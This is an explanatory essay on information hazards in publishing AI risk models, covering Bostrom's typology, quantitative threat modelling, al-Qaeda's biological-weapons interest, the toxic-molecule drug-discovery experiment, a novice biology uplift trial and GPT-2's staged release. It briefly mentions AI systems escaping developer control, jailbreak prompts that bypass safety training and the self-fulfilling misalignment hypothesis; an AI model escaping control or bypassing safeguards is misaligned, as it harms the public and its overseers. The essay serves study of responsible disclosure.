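# Information hazards in AI safety: whether accurate models of AI risk can be dangerous to publish

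## What an information hazard is and what a model of AI risk contains

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work consists of written accounts by researchers, companies and public bodies of how a criminal might use a chatbot to plan an attack, or how an AI system might escape its developers' control while pursuing aims they did not intend (known as misalignment). People need these accounts in order to prepare, but a correct account of how a catastrophe could happen is also partly a guide to causing one, and it may frighten companies or governments into acting rashly. A warning can therefore add to the danger because it is accurate, since a saboteur gets little use out of a mistaken account.

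This problem is usually called an "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom excluded false information because the ways it does damage are mostly obvious. A false rumour that an AI system had escaped from a laboratory would therefore fall outside his definition, even if it started a panic.

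The definition also requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on catastrophic risks, notes in an explainer that a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group prefers the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific reason to expect harm, so that the stronger label doesn't cover, for instance, all of biology.

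Information can meet this definition and still be worth publishing. Bostrom explicitly declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. He acknowledged that thinking about existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) might do more harm than good, but he hoped that on balance it would reduce these risks.

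### Six ways in which information can carry a risk

Bostrom sorted information hazards into six modes, according to what passes from one person to another. His examples come mostly from weapons, biology and ordinary social life. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of the modes in AI risk.

| Mode | What creates the risk | An illustration from AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific data | The exact wording that makes a particular chatbot ignore its safety training |
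| Idea | A general idea, even without the details | A company's announcement that its system can find serious software flaws unaided, even if the company keeps every flaw secret |
| Attention | Pointing at a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public | An official ranking of the AI-assisted attacks that specialists fear most |
| Template | A pattern that others can copy | A close description of how one criminal gang divides its work between people and AI agents |
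| Signalling | What a statement reveals about whoever makes it | A company's warning that its unreleased model is dangerous, which also advertises that the model is powerful |
| Evocation | The manner of telling | A vivid story of an AI takeover that frightens readers whom a table of probabilities would leave calm |

Data hazards are the easiest to recognise, and most secrecy rules deal with them. Idea hazards are harder to contain. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared team needs to work out the rest. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible makes imitation more likely.

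The attention hazard is a counterargument to the common defence that "it's all on the internet anyway". Bostrom argued that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a huge search task, and anyone who points to the most potent few makes that search easier. Public discussion therefore becomes more useful to an attacker as defenders focus it on their worst vulnerabilities. An article in Time may be an example, although its complaint is different. It says that AI companies and those around them concentrate too heavily on a single scenario, the lone terrorist with a virus, and neglect the other chemical, biological and nuclear ones. If that is so, a reader could easily find out which scenario specialists take most seriously.

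Signalling can do harm by driving people away from a subject. Bostrom observed that some topics attract cranks, and that serious academics may avoid those topics for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Those who stay may suffer undeserved damage to their reputations, and society may end up leaving an important question to less able people. Speculation about AI catastrophe fit that description fairly well, at least in 2011.

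### What a risk model contains

A risk model, which many writers call a "threat model", describes how AI could cause a catastrophe, including who or what acts, by which steps, under which conditions and with what probability. Developers increasingly have to produce such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define.

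*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, sets out one detailed method. The researchers first choose scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). For cyberattacks, standard lists of all three gave them 560 possible combinations, which they narrowed down by asking which had happened before, which were plausible and where AI would help the attacker most. For each remaining scenario, they estimate four things: how many actors attempt it, how often each one tries in a year, how likely each necessary step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

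A risk model can describe the same danger at three levels of detail: the general claim that the danger exists, the causal pathway by which it would come about, and the specific details someone would need to carry it out. An example that is harmless to describe is the fraud in which a caller uses AI to imitate a relative's voice and begs for money.

The general claim, that criminals do this and people lose money by it, is not secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes such harms as well documented but finds that systematic data on their extent are limited. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. AARP, the American association for older people, says that the total includes voice-cloning calls from a supposed "family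 in distress", and that older adults bore $352 million of the losses.

The causal pathway is the sequence that leads from a capability to a loss. A gang (the actor) chooses an older person (the target) and telephones with a cloned voice (the vector). The victim must answer, believe the voice, and pay before checking the story with anybody. The FBI's explanation of the last step, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports it, is that fakes have become lifelike and that fraudsters use panic to hurry their victims. Put into the form that Murray and colleagues use, the pathway becomes a multiplication:

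expected yearly loss = gangs × calls per gang × P(answers) × P(believes) × P(pays) × loss per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 gangs each make 1,000 calls a year. Half the victims answer, one in five of those believes the voice, and one in ten of the believers pays $5,000. The 200,000 calls then produce 2,000 payments and a yearly loss of $10 million. This is the situation without AI, which Murray and colleagues call the baseline. If AI doubles the share of people who believe the voice and triples the number of calls, the loss rises to $60 million, of which $50 million is due to AI. If families then learned to hang up and ring back, and the share who pay fell by half, the loss would drop to $30 million.

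Real models are more complicated than a product of single numbers. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, then draw repeatedly from the resulting distributions to see how widely the answer varies. The steps are also more closely related than simple multiplication suggests. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others. Suitable data can be hard to find too. Dividing the FBI's total losses by its number of complaints gives about $40,000 a case, but that would be a poor value for "loss per success" here because AARP says the total includes fraudulent investment schemes. And when an AI system is itself the actor, as in a model of misalignment, the scenario has no version without AI to use as a baseline.

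The specific details would be the name of the voice software, its settings, the wording of the call, and the kind of account used to move the money out before a bank notices.

### Which hazards attach to which level

The details are clearly a data hazard, because they give a fraudster abilities he may not have been able to acquire himself. The pathway is harder to classify, because a bank and a gang both want to know which step fails most often. In the invented example, that step is the payment, since nine in ten people who believe the story never pay. A bank would put its warning at that step, and a gang would work on that part of its story. A single figure can be sensitive for the same reason. For example, separate payment rates for a calm story and a frantic one would show a gang which to tell.

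That may be why experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that a risk model's structure was often more useful to share than its raw numbers, which they considered more sensitive and harder to apply in other settings. Even so, they favoured sharing only higher-level insights widely, and keeping detailed scenarios, numbers and some of the structure for trusted technical bodies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' safety policies, supports publishing slightly more. It credits one developer for publishing a list of threat scenarios in general terms, and recommends that the company add the causal pathways with sensitive details redacted.

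A list of scenarios also carries some hazard. When specialists narrow 560 combinations to a handful and publish those, they do much of the search that Bostrom described, even if they withhold every step. How much this matters depends on what readers already know, and for voice fraud it hardly matters.

Danger does not rise steadily with detail. A state laboratory may need only the idea, while a lone amateur would need step-by-step instructions. Some harms can occur without any detail. Merely claiming that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage could set off a race in which developers or states cut safety work to avoid falling behind. Removing the technical passages from a document does not reduce this risk, and most current proposals for sharing redacted risk models address only misuse.

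Jackson and colleagues observe that nobody can check models of AI catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened. So when a model is published, usually nobody knows whether it is accurate as a whole. But its potential for misuse depends on the accuracy of its parts. A model's total probability may be little better than a guess, while one step in the pathway, such as a working method for getting around a safeguard, is correct and immediately usable.

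### Hazard, net harm and restriction

Three claims about a piece of information need different evidence: that it is hazardous, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that somebody should therefore restrict it. Discussions of information hazards often conflate them.

Information qualifies as a hazard if there is a believable way it could lead to harm, so Bostrom's category is very broad. It includes spoilers for football matches. Bostrom also remarked that a criminal faces an information hazard, from the criminal's own point of view, when somebody might tell the police where he is. Knowing that something is an information hazard therefore helps little in deciding what to do with it.

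Publishing information does net harm if its benefits are outweighed by its counterfactual effect, which is the harm it adds beyond what would have followed from what people would have learned anyway. Information about voice fraud is a hazard, because with every news report about it, some would-be fraudster learns that the trick works. But publishing a general description of the trick almost certainly does no net harm, because fraudsters already know about it and many of their victims do not. Publishing a tested script for the call, by contrast, would do net harm.

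Restriction is also justified only if someone is in a position to restrict the information, the attempt has a fair chance of working, and its drawbacks are acceptable. One drawback is the chance of abuse, since such policies have, as Bostrom noted, often served special interests. A file that thousands of people have already copied may be harmful on balance, but trying to suppress it would be hopeless. People who agree about every hazard in a document can still disagree about releasing it. EA Forum's *Information hazard*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, attributes disagreement about suppression to differences in moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself or whether limiting liberty is wrong, and to differences over what suppression would achieve.

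When a hazard does call for a remedy, there are options besides restricting information. Researchers can put less effort into finding certain things out. Bostrom suggested that the remedy may be more information when the danger comes from partial knowledge, and a better format when it comes from the presentation. A developer worried about an evocation hazard could publish the table of probabilities and leave out the short story.

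### Infohazards, exfohazards and the routes to harm

Some people, partly under the influence of science fiction, use the abbreviation "infohazard" only for information that harms the person who learns it. Convergence Analysis regards this as a mistake, because such cases are a small part of Bostrom's category and seldom the worrying part. Others have proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the person who learns it, and "exfohazard" for information that harms other people. The genome of a dangerous virus is an exfohazard, because reading it is harmless but a reader could use it to harm others. In practice, "exfohazard" has come to include the judgment that the information should be restricted. A contributor to the online discussion *publishing alignment research and infohazards*, for example, defines it as "information that should not be leaked".

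Technical writing on AI tends to use "information hazard" in a narrower sense than Bostrom's. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence, describes information-hazard risk as the release of "material that could meaningfully increase misuse capability". A laboratory can use that definition to decide whether to share a dataset, but the definition leaves out most of the ways a general warning could do harm. Bostrom's broader sense is more useful for assessing those harms.

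An accurate model of AI risk could lead to harm in four commonly discussed ways. The first is misuse, in which a person who wants to cause harm learns from the model which method to try or how to make it work. The second is faster development, in which a company or state concludes from warnings about AI's power that it must build the technology before its rivals do. The third is extortion or violence, in which someone uses the credible prospect of catastrophe to make threats, or attacks the people who seem about to cause it. The fourth involves AI systems themselves, which are trained on published text. Under a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment, training on descriptions of misaligned systems might make them more likely to behave like those systems.

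## How a published risk model can guide misuse

Risk models contain specialists' judgement about which of many possible attacks would work. The main argument that publishing these models aids misuse is that this judgement is what makes them useful to an attacker. The models seldom contain step-by-step instructions, which people who worry about misuse often imagine a reader finding.

A published risk model can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard when attackers can't tell in advance which of their options would fail. In his example, a country that talks mainly about defending itself against viral attacks may lead an enemy to conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals, even if nobody in that country has described a virus.

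### What a shortlist is worth

Some invented numbers make the size of the effect easier to see. Suppose an attacker faces 100 possible routes, of which 4 would work. He doesn't know which, so he tries them one at a time in random order and never repeats a failure. The expected number of tries, counting the successful one, is

(100 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 20.2

The formula follows from how the 4 working routes divide the 96 failures into five groups: one before the first working route, one after the last, and three in between. In a random order, all five groups have the same average length, which is 96/5, or 19.2. The attacker therefore fails 19.2 times on average and succeeds on the next try.

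Suppose specialists publish a shortlist of 10 routes, of which 3 work. The expected number of tries becomes (10 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 2.75. The shortlist cuts the search to about a seventh of its length without explaining how to carry out any of the routes.

Averages understate how much this matters for a small group, which would probably run out of money or get caught long before its twentieth attempt. The table below therefore also gives the chance that a group limited to three attempts succeeds at least once.

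| What the attacker knows | Expected tries to first success | Chance of success within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: 100 routes, 4 of which work | 20.2 | 12% |
| Enough to rule out 50 hopeless routes | 10.2 | 23% |
| A shortlist of 10, of which 3 work | 2.75 | 71% |
| A shortlist of 10, of which 1 works | 5.5 | 30% |
| A shortlist of 10, none of which works | 28.2 | 0% |

Even a shortlist with only one working route among its ten more than doubles the three-try group's chances. A list with no working routes leaves the attacker worse off than no list at all, because he wastes ten tries before he starts on the other 90. So the hazard comes from the list's accuracy, which is consistent with Bostrom's definition.

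The example makes several assumptions that often fail in real cases. It assumes that each attempt takes a lot of time, money or effort. But in the voice fraud described earlier, an attempt is a telephone call, and a gang that makes a thousand calls a year can find the best story by trial and error, so a list that saved it 17 calls would hardly help. The example also assumes that an attacker can try again after failing, and that he learns nothing about the remaining routes from a failure. It leaves out defenders, who can read the same list and close some of the routes. Finally, it assumes that a route works equally well for everyone, but one that works for a trained chemist may not work for anyone else.

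The attacker must also trust the ranked list. Neither he nor its publisher can check it against past catastrophes, so he has to rely on the publisher's reputation. This suggests that a list from a respected laboratory or government body is more hazardous than the same list posted anonymously.

An attacker who could already rule out half of the 100 routes gains less from the shortlist than one who knew nothing, and one who had already compiled the same shortlist gains nothing. A state that could afford to test all 100 routes at once would save some money. Publishing the shortlist therefore makes the most difference to people who can make only a few attempts and don't know where to start.

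### Al-Qaeda and the warnings about biological weapons

The best-known historical case is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion, and he published an excerpt in *The Atlantic* in 2004. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, reprints the excerpt with the same cuts.

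Al-Zawahiri wrote of biological and chemical weapons that, despite their danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that such weapons were easy to make from materials anyone could get. The programme began the following month.

This is close to a textbook attention hazard, and it is unusual because the attacker himself names the warnings as the cause. The Center suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Searchers in Afghanistan later allegedly found a photograph of him holding the bag.

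George Tenet, the former director of the CIA, wrote instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet was right, al-Qaeda learned from a real attack, which Western officials could not have hidden by being discreet. Both accounts could be true, especially if the Tokyo attack helped prompt officials to voice their worries in public. Al-Zawahiri's remark is good evidence of how he remembered becoming interested, but it doesn't show whether al-Qaeda would have found the idea anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

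He credited Western officials with the general claim that these weapons were terrible and easy to produce, not with teaching al-Qaeda how to make them. To learn that, he had read most of a book on the subject and followed its references to other books and to articles in scientific journals. But he concluded that finding a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

Al-Qaeda's later experience suggests that the claim about ease was badly wrong, at least in its own case. It budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000 for the programme. It recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who travelled to Europe, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri was dissatisfied and dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked in a laboratory in Kandahar, which al-Qaeda abandoned when the invasion began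 in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and better equipment, but the only anthrax it acquired was a harmless strain used for vaccines.

In the arithmetic above, the warnings added a route to al-Qaeda's list that the group was unable to follow. The programme ended because of a war, and a group with better luck in recruiting might have got further from the same starting point. So although the warnings arguably did some good by drawing al-Qaeda's time and people into a project that came to nothing, this single failure offers little reassurance.

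### The drug-discovery software that designed toxic molecules

The al-Qaeda case concerns a warning about weapons in general. A 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is closer to the modern problem because it dealt with the misuse of AI and its authors had to decide what to leave out.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited it to give a talk on how such software could be misused. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later presentation by the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces the opening page of the resulting paper. He and his co-authors wrote there that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", although they had worked with such tools for decades and had even run projects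 on Ebola and on neurotoxins.

The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicts will be toxic. The researchers reversed this scoring and directed the search towards compounds resembling VX, a nerve agent that can kill in a dose of a few milligrams. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

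According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers wondered whether running the program at all had crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to narrow down the results or test any of them. They stated in the paper that they were withholding details of the approach, although the reviewers could see them. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details, beyond those the researchers had already withheld, as Ekins recalls, and publication took five months.

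The 40,000 molecules would give a poisoner who already knew about VX tens of thousands more candidates, but no way to tell which of them anyone could make or whether the predictions were right. Narrowing them to a handful would have been the valuable step for an attacker, and the researchers declined to do it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, likewise says that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how much it would then produce, but did not prove that the particular molecules were toxic.

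The paper did publish the idea that software built to avoid poisons can look for them instead. It is harder to say whether this shortened anybody's search. Ekins and his colleagues had never thought of the idea despite decades of experience, which is some evidence that a chemist with bad intentions probably hadn't either. On the other hand, Scientific American reports that once Ekins and his colleague Fabio Urbina thought about the invitation, they hit on the idea quickly. A malicious chemist would already be asking how the technology could be misused, a question the company considered only when a conference organiser raised it. So the paper may have made little difference to the people best able to use the idea, and more to people who knew too little chemistry to do much with it.

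Withholding the details also did little to reduce the attention hazard, and could have increased it. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of its value. The toxic-molecule paper was covered by *The Economist*, the *Washington Post* and many other outlets, and led to invitations from the White House and from workshops on chemical weapons. In his later presentation, Ekins said that publication had led more people to engage with misuse, but he also asked whether the paper should have been published at all.

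Experts outside the company disagreed about how much the result mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. She thought restricting such software could be premature until someone showed that it would help to develop a weapon. Elana Fertig, a quantitative methods specialist at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that generating so many candidates so fast could still speed up the work. They were disagreeing about which part of making a chemical weapon is hard. The software removes the difficulty if it lies in thinking of a molecule, but helps an attacker little if it lies in making the substance and surviving the process.

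### Whether information is what attackers lack

Experiments can test that question, at least for beginners in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 76, chosen at random, could use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

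The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Access to AI made no detectable difference on this measure.

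This result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times that in the internet group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. The trial was designed for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants succeeded in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

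Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They treat the top of that range as a likely ceiling on the average effect. The estimate is reasonable, but they chose this analysis after the trial had ended, and an effect near the ceiling would not be trivial.

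As the weeks passed, participants with chatbots came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them succeed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to convey in a demonstration than in text. In the DNA task, the chatbots also often gave wrong answers, which the novices were poorly equipped to notice.

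The trial matters to the search argument mainly because everybody in both groups already had the route. The researchers had chosen the goal, divided it into tasks and put the tasks in order, so nobody had to work out which approach to try. They had also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which al-Qaeda's programme had trouble with. More than nine in ten participants still failed, so knowing which route to take is probably a small part of the difficulty for a novice.

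The two factors multiply, as they do in the method of Murray and colleagues. If the group in the invented example can make only one attempt, it has a 4% chance of choosing a working route at random and a 30% chance of choosing one from the shortlist. If it can carry out a working route one time in twenty, which is close to the completion rates in the trial, the shortlist raises its chance of success from 0.2% to 1.5%. If it has trained staff and succeeds half the time, the shortlist raises that chance from 2% to 15%. The shortlist multiplies the chance of success by 7.5 in both cases, but nearly all of the added harm comes from the group with trained staff.

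Most of the trial's participants were undergraduates, and the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They note that AI systems have helped trained scientists in other studies, perhaps because an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. They also caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the researchers point out that specialised biology systems released since then make fewer of the errors that held the novices back. So the null result is some reassurance about amateurs using chatbots from that time, but almost none about a well-funded group that employs biologists.

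Biology may also be a misleading guide to other fields, because so much of it depends on hands-on skill. When an attack consists entirely of typing, such as writing prompts that bypass a chatbot's safety training, the attacker mostly needs information, and a tested set of instructions can be the whole attack.

### Which level of detail the argument fits

The search argument also applies to some extent to the general claim that a danger exists. Al-Zawahiri's message indicates that a broad warning can direct an attacker towards a class of weapon. But he still had to work out everything within that class, and the claim that interested him misled him about the cost. Such claims would also be nearly impossible to suppress when cabinet ministers make them on television.

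The argument that a published risk model saves an attacker searching applies least to specific details, such as settings and quantities. An attacker who wants these has already chosen a route, and they improve his chance of carrying it out. Such details can be a serious data hazard, and in some fields the worst one, but the case for withholding them doesn't depend on how much searching they save.

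The argument is most convincing for descriptions of causal pathways, especially those that compare several and rank them by likelihood of success. An attacker who reads about a single pathway learns that it may be worth trying. If the document compares ten and gives a probability for each step, he also learns which to try first and where he is likely to fail. This helps most if he has the skill to carry out an attack but no clear idea of which to attempt. Nobody knows how many such people there are, though al-Qaeda spent two years looking for one and had to settle for Sufaat.

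If this is right, removing the technical instructions from a risk model but leaving the ranking in place addresses only part of the misuse problem. The rejected scenarios also need care. If a team starts with 100 routes and publishes the 90 it dismissed in an appendix, believing them harmless, a reader who knows the original 100 can identify the other ten by elimination.

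## Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers

The main reply to the misuse argument is that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. In 2011, when American advisers wanted scientific journals to withhold details of a laboratory-made bird flu virus, the editors of *Science* worried about the effect on other flu researchers. They said in a statement, quoted in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, that many of these researchers had a "bona fide need to know" the details to protect the public.

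The strength of this reply depends on what defenders manage to do. In the earlier invented example, a published shortlist raised a small group's chance of success from 12% to 71%. If defenders read the list and close two of its three working routes, the group still has a 30% chance, which is worse for the public than the original 12%. Publication makes the public safer only if defenders close all three.

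### What the balance depends on

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, and when it helps defenders more. The paper borrows the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where it describes how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

Publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have worked out the information themselves or learned it from other attackers. They must also find the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Even defensive research can help them, because the design of a detection system shows them what to avoid.

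Publication gives little help to the least capable attackers, who can't apply the knowledge, or to the most capable, who would discover it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them a "Goldilocks zone", and which attackers fall within it depends on what the researchers publish. A very difficult insight extends the zone to more capable attackers, because hardly anybody could have had it alone, while ready-made code extends it to people with almost no skill.

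Like attackers, defenders gain from publication only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. But for defenders to gain, someone also has to start work on a solution, an effective solution has to be possible, and it has to reach everyone who is exposed. A warning helps most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know which to look at. It helps less when there is just one obvious way to misuse a technology, because defenders have probably already thought of it.

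Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and should disregard the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. If ten laboratories each publish a dangerous method because the other nine are about to, no single paper makes much difference, but together they make the method public. Their advice is good for a field that can agree on a common rule, but it is less convincing when one rival is certain to publish whatever the others do, since a laboratory that holds back then protects nobody.

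The framework covers only the effect on deliberate misuse. It leaves out other dangers, such as military instability, and the wider benefits of open science. Those benefits could make a publication worthwhile overall even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Why software flaws are a favourable case

People who find a software flaw commonly tell the vendor first and publish once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. According to the framework, this often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since there is a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. The argument assumes that patches arrive before attacks, so it would weaken if attackers became much faster.

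Few other dangers have all these features, as the examples that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss make clear.

| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | What would deploying it take? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Yes, a patch | An automatic update |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up the master-key system | Changing locks by hand all over the world |
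| How to make a virus that is hard to vaccinate against | Perhaps none | Years of research, with no guarantee of success |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | Almost none | Shelters, whose builders learn nothing from a centrifuge design |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Partly, through software that detects fakes | Monitoring telephone calls, with false alarms |

Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published the master-key method in 2003, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. He had acknowledged that no simple countermeasure fully worked short of replacing the whole system. Publication was normal practice in computer security, but locks can't be updated automatically the way software can.

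Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more often than the software. AI imitates things that people do, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are slow and difficult to change. They cite a 2019 case in which criminals used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The impersonation was possible because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody would want to give up.

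Attackers can train their systems to evade software that detects AI-generated material, which is the obvious remedy. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could study the threat. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they also trained the detector on many of them. Large technology companies would also gain less from publication than one might expect, because they employ enough AI researchers to discover many of these methods themselves.

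The two researchers tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They relied on argument and comparison, not measurement. The FBI's reported losses from AI-related scams for 2025 fit their expectation that society would find such fraud hard to patch. But criminals caused those losses with working software, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of publishing a description.

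Their criteria lead to different answers for different risk models. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct a weakness for every user at once, if it knows how, so publishing a description of that weakness is close to the software case. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall the copies. If a publication describes how AI could deceive voters, it is not obvious who could apply a fix.

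### The staged release of GPT-2

The debate that prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's paper began in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced a text generator called GPT-2. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could write several coherent paragraphs on a topic the user chose. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

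The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It described its decision as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. In May it released a medium-sized version and began sharing the larger ones with selected partners. It released a larger version in August and the full model in November.

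Some critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 thought the model was harmless, and others thought the danger was a reason to publish it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued both. He first criticised the delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them, as in computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected that the company had hinted at dangers without backing up its claims. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make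 and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI soon knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By November, others had released models larger than the one OpenAI was still holding back.

The delay did leave time for some research. In a survey by Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of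 every threat.

That finding doesn't settle who was right. The public had no access to OpenAI's full model for nearly the whole period, so there would probably be little sign of misuse whether the delay worked or the model was harmless. A leak can also cut a delay short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

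OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a working tool that would have written fake articles for anybody who ran it, but published a description of the risks by listing the abuses it feared in its announcement. The EFF complained partly that this description was too thin. The case is therefore evidence about how long a company can keep a tool to itself, but it provides very little evidence about whether an accurate account of a danger helps attackers.

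### The public warning about mirror life

A closer parallel is the warning about mirror bacteria that biologists published in December 2024, which was effectively a risk model. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth mostly uses only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and predators that limit bacterial populations, so all of them might fail against it. The biologists feared that it could spread unchecked and infect people, animals and plants.

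Nobody can build such an organism yet. Two of the authors, writing for Think Global Health, put the possibility 10 to 30 years away.

In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article, Ornes (2026) traces the general claim that mirror life could be dangerous to 1992, when Purdue University chemists pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. A *Wired* article repeated the warning in 2010. Yet in 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to find exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. John Glass, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist was in the room.

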